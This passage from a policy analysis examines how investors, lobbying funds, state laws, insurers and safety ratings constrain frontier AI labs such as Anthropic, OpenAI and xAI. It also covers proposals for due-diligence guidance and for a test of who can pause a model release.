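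A revenue threshold can also exclude labs that are funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence has no customers and falls below the $500 million threshold, so California's main duties would not apply to it, however capable its models become.

Governments can also act without a law written for the purpose. The US administration's crackdown on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 stopped the model within days. None of the published investor contracts would have let a shareholder do that. But officials who can act that fast can also punish a lab for being cautious, as Anthropic said they did in the Pentagon dispute. Stanciuc reports that the S-1 mentions a White House framework for reviewing models before release, and that Anthropic thinks regulators could treat it worse than its rivals.

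#### Investors who spend money on AI policy

Investors can weaken legal checks as well as their own. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Thinking Machines Lab, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

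The fund's supporters argue that 50 different sets of state rules would burden small companies and help China overtake the United States. This objection is reasonable for many state laws but weak for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. President Trump took the same side in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

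Some AI money supports regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Leading the Future had started with at least $100 million. Even $100 million is only about 0.02% of US venture investment in the first nine months of 2026, so opposing a law can cost an investor far less than a lab would lose from a delayed release.

Laws can end up weaker than their sponsors wanted for reasons other than money. Hochul may have agreed with critics of the original RAISE Act, and a law that matches California's is easier for companies to follow. The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from that of the lobbyists' arguments. Still, a boom gives one side of the debate much more to spend when labs are growing fastest.

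### Insurers and safety ratings

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for bad practice and refuse the worst risks. This check works best when accidents are common enough for insurers to price the risk and the company needs insurance. Neither condition holds well for catastrophic AI risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic's S-1 says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

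Insurers also cap their payouts, so, like shareholders, they have no extra reason to worry about the very worst accidents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the amount was much lower.

The same report said that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle legal claims because insurance was hard to get. Insurers' reluctance could have made investors more careful, since an uninsured lab might spend their money on damages, but it did not prevent the record rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic in the next eight months. A boom also weakens insurers' influence over labs. A company that can't operate without insurance has to accept the insurer's conditions, but a lab as rich as Anthropic can go without it.

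Investors can use published ratings for free. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. Outside experts grade labs on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In July 2025, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C and xAI got a D.

Less than six months later, xAI raised more than its target, so its poor grade did not stop investors from funding it during the boom. A single round doesn't rule out that they would have paid more for a lab with a better grade. Anthropic's sharp rise in value doesn't show that investors reward good grades either, because its revenue also grew faster than its rivals'.

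A safety rating would have more force if investors' rules required a minimum grade, as many funds' rules do for credit ratings. Those funds may buy only bonds with a good rating, so a downgrade forces them to sell. If pension funds wrote a minimum safety grade into their rules for venture firms, a lab with a D would lose access to some of their money. But a boom can corrupt a rating system. In the 2000s, credit rating agencies earned fees from the firms whose mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top grades to many bonds that later failed. The Future of Life Institute does not have that conflict of interest, though critics can point out that it has long argued for slowing AI development.

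### Could investors' own checks be made stronger?

#### Guidance, a code and targeted enforcement

Aran and Packin want to improve due diligence without making it compulsory. They propose that the SEC describe what counts as reasonable diligence, with more expected for riskier companies. The baseline would include verifying accounts, assessing governance and checking founders' backgrounds. For very large deals or sensitive industries, the SEC could recommend an independent audit.

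They expect guidance to help by letting investors take more time. If all investors followed the same official standard, one who asked hard questions would no longer seem difficult. This is the right problem to address, because the extra week of checking in the earlier example was worth taking if every rival took it too.

The second proposal is a voluntary code of conduct for venture firms, perhaps developed with help from the National Venture Capital Association, whose principles already call for "reasonable and appropriate due diligence". Firms that signed could advertise this to limited partners. The third is to prosecute only the worst cases. Aran and Packin cite a pharmacy and its private-equity owner that paid $21.36 million in 2019 to settle claims of defrauding the US government. Prosecutors had argued that the owner was responsible because it exercised substantial control over the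 pharmacy.

That precedent could discourage investors from getting involved. If control makes an investor liable, investors are safest without it, and Amazon and Google already hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. A rule that punished investors for ignoring safety evidence they had might likewise discourage them from asking for it. Enforcement would work better if it also punished investors for failing to ask.

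The proposals have other limits. Aran and Packin acknowledge that the SEC has too few staff to watch thousands of start-ups, and that investors might treat a standard as a list of boxes to tick. They also consider the view that innovation requires tolerating some failures. Germany's Neuer Markt, a stock exchange for young companies, imposed public-company rules and still suffered widespread fraud before it collapsed.

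The price-of-innovation argument is stronger for fraud than for AI safety. Investors in a fraudulent start-up lose money they agreed to risk, although employees and customers suffer too. People harmed by a dangerous model may never have agreed to the risk. Aran and Packin designed their proposals with fraud in mind, and their baseline list would not require investors to ask about a lab's dangerous-capability tests. The code would need an additional section for companies whose products could cause mass harm.

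A bigger obstacle is that a code for venture firms would not bind large corporate investors such as Amazon and Nvidia. A lab that disliked a venture firm's questions could raise money from those companies instead, much as weaker borrowers turned to other lenders after the 2013 guidance on bank loans.

The idea that suits AI labs best is monitoring between funding rounds. Some venture firms are exploring software that connects to a company's own systems, with its permission, and tracks its cash, legal compliance and governance. Aran and Packin see it as a way to notice new warning signs, but they warn that people may stop looking for themselves if they assume the software would have caught a problem. An equivalent for safety might report security incidents, overdue tests and departures from the safety team, so that investors would not depend on a check that went out of date with the next model.

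#### Who can say no, and who pays?

Sharma proposes a test that any investor can apply, with or without a vote. The investor checks who has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

He says a company should write down who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can overrule it. Anyone who overrules a pause should have to record their reasons before the release. He also says the finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and managers' pay. The company should quickly report any breach to a board committee, which should produce a plan to correct it.

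Anthropic does well on the second part because, when it filed, it had enough cash to pay suppliers for 90 days without any sales. Its answer on authority is less complete because the chief executive helps decide whether the risk assessments are adequate, so a safety team that wanted a pause might have to persuade the person responsible for growth. OpenAI's formal arrangement looks stronger because the attorneys general secured a committee that can halt a release. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that it can stop work in practice.

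The part about consequences is the hardest to judge from outside. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a review process when Microsoft ran a test in India without review, but OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the breach only through an employee. An investor using Sharma's test could ask a lab about the last three exceptions it made to its safety rules, who approved them and when the board found out.

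The safety questions are easy to ask, and a careful lab could answer them without revealing trade secrets. But a lab in demand can decline to answer, and an investor who wants the shares will probably buy them anyway. Regulators could require labs to include the answers in every prospectus and in the plans that California already makes them publish. Investors would then get the answers without having to bargain, and the public would see them too.
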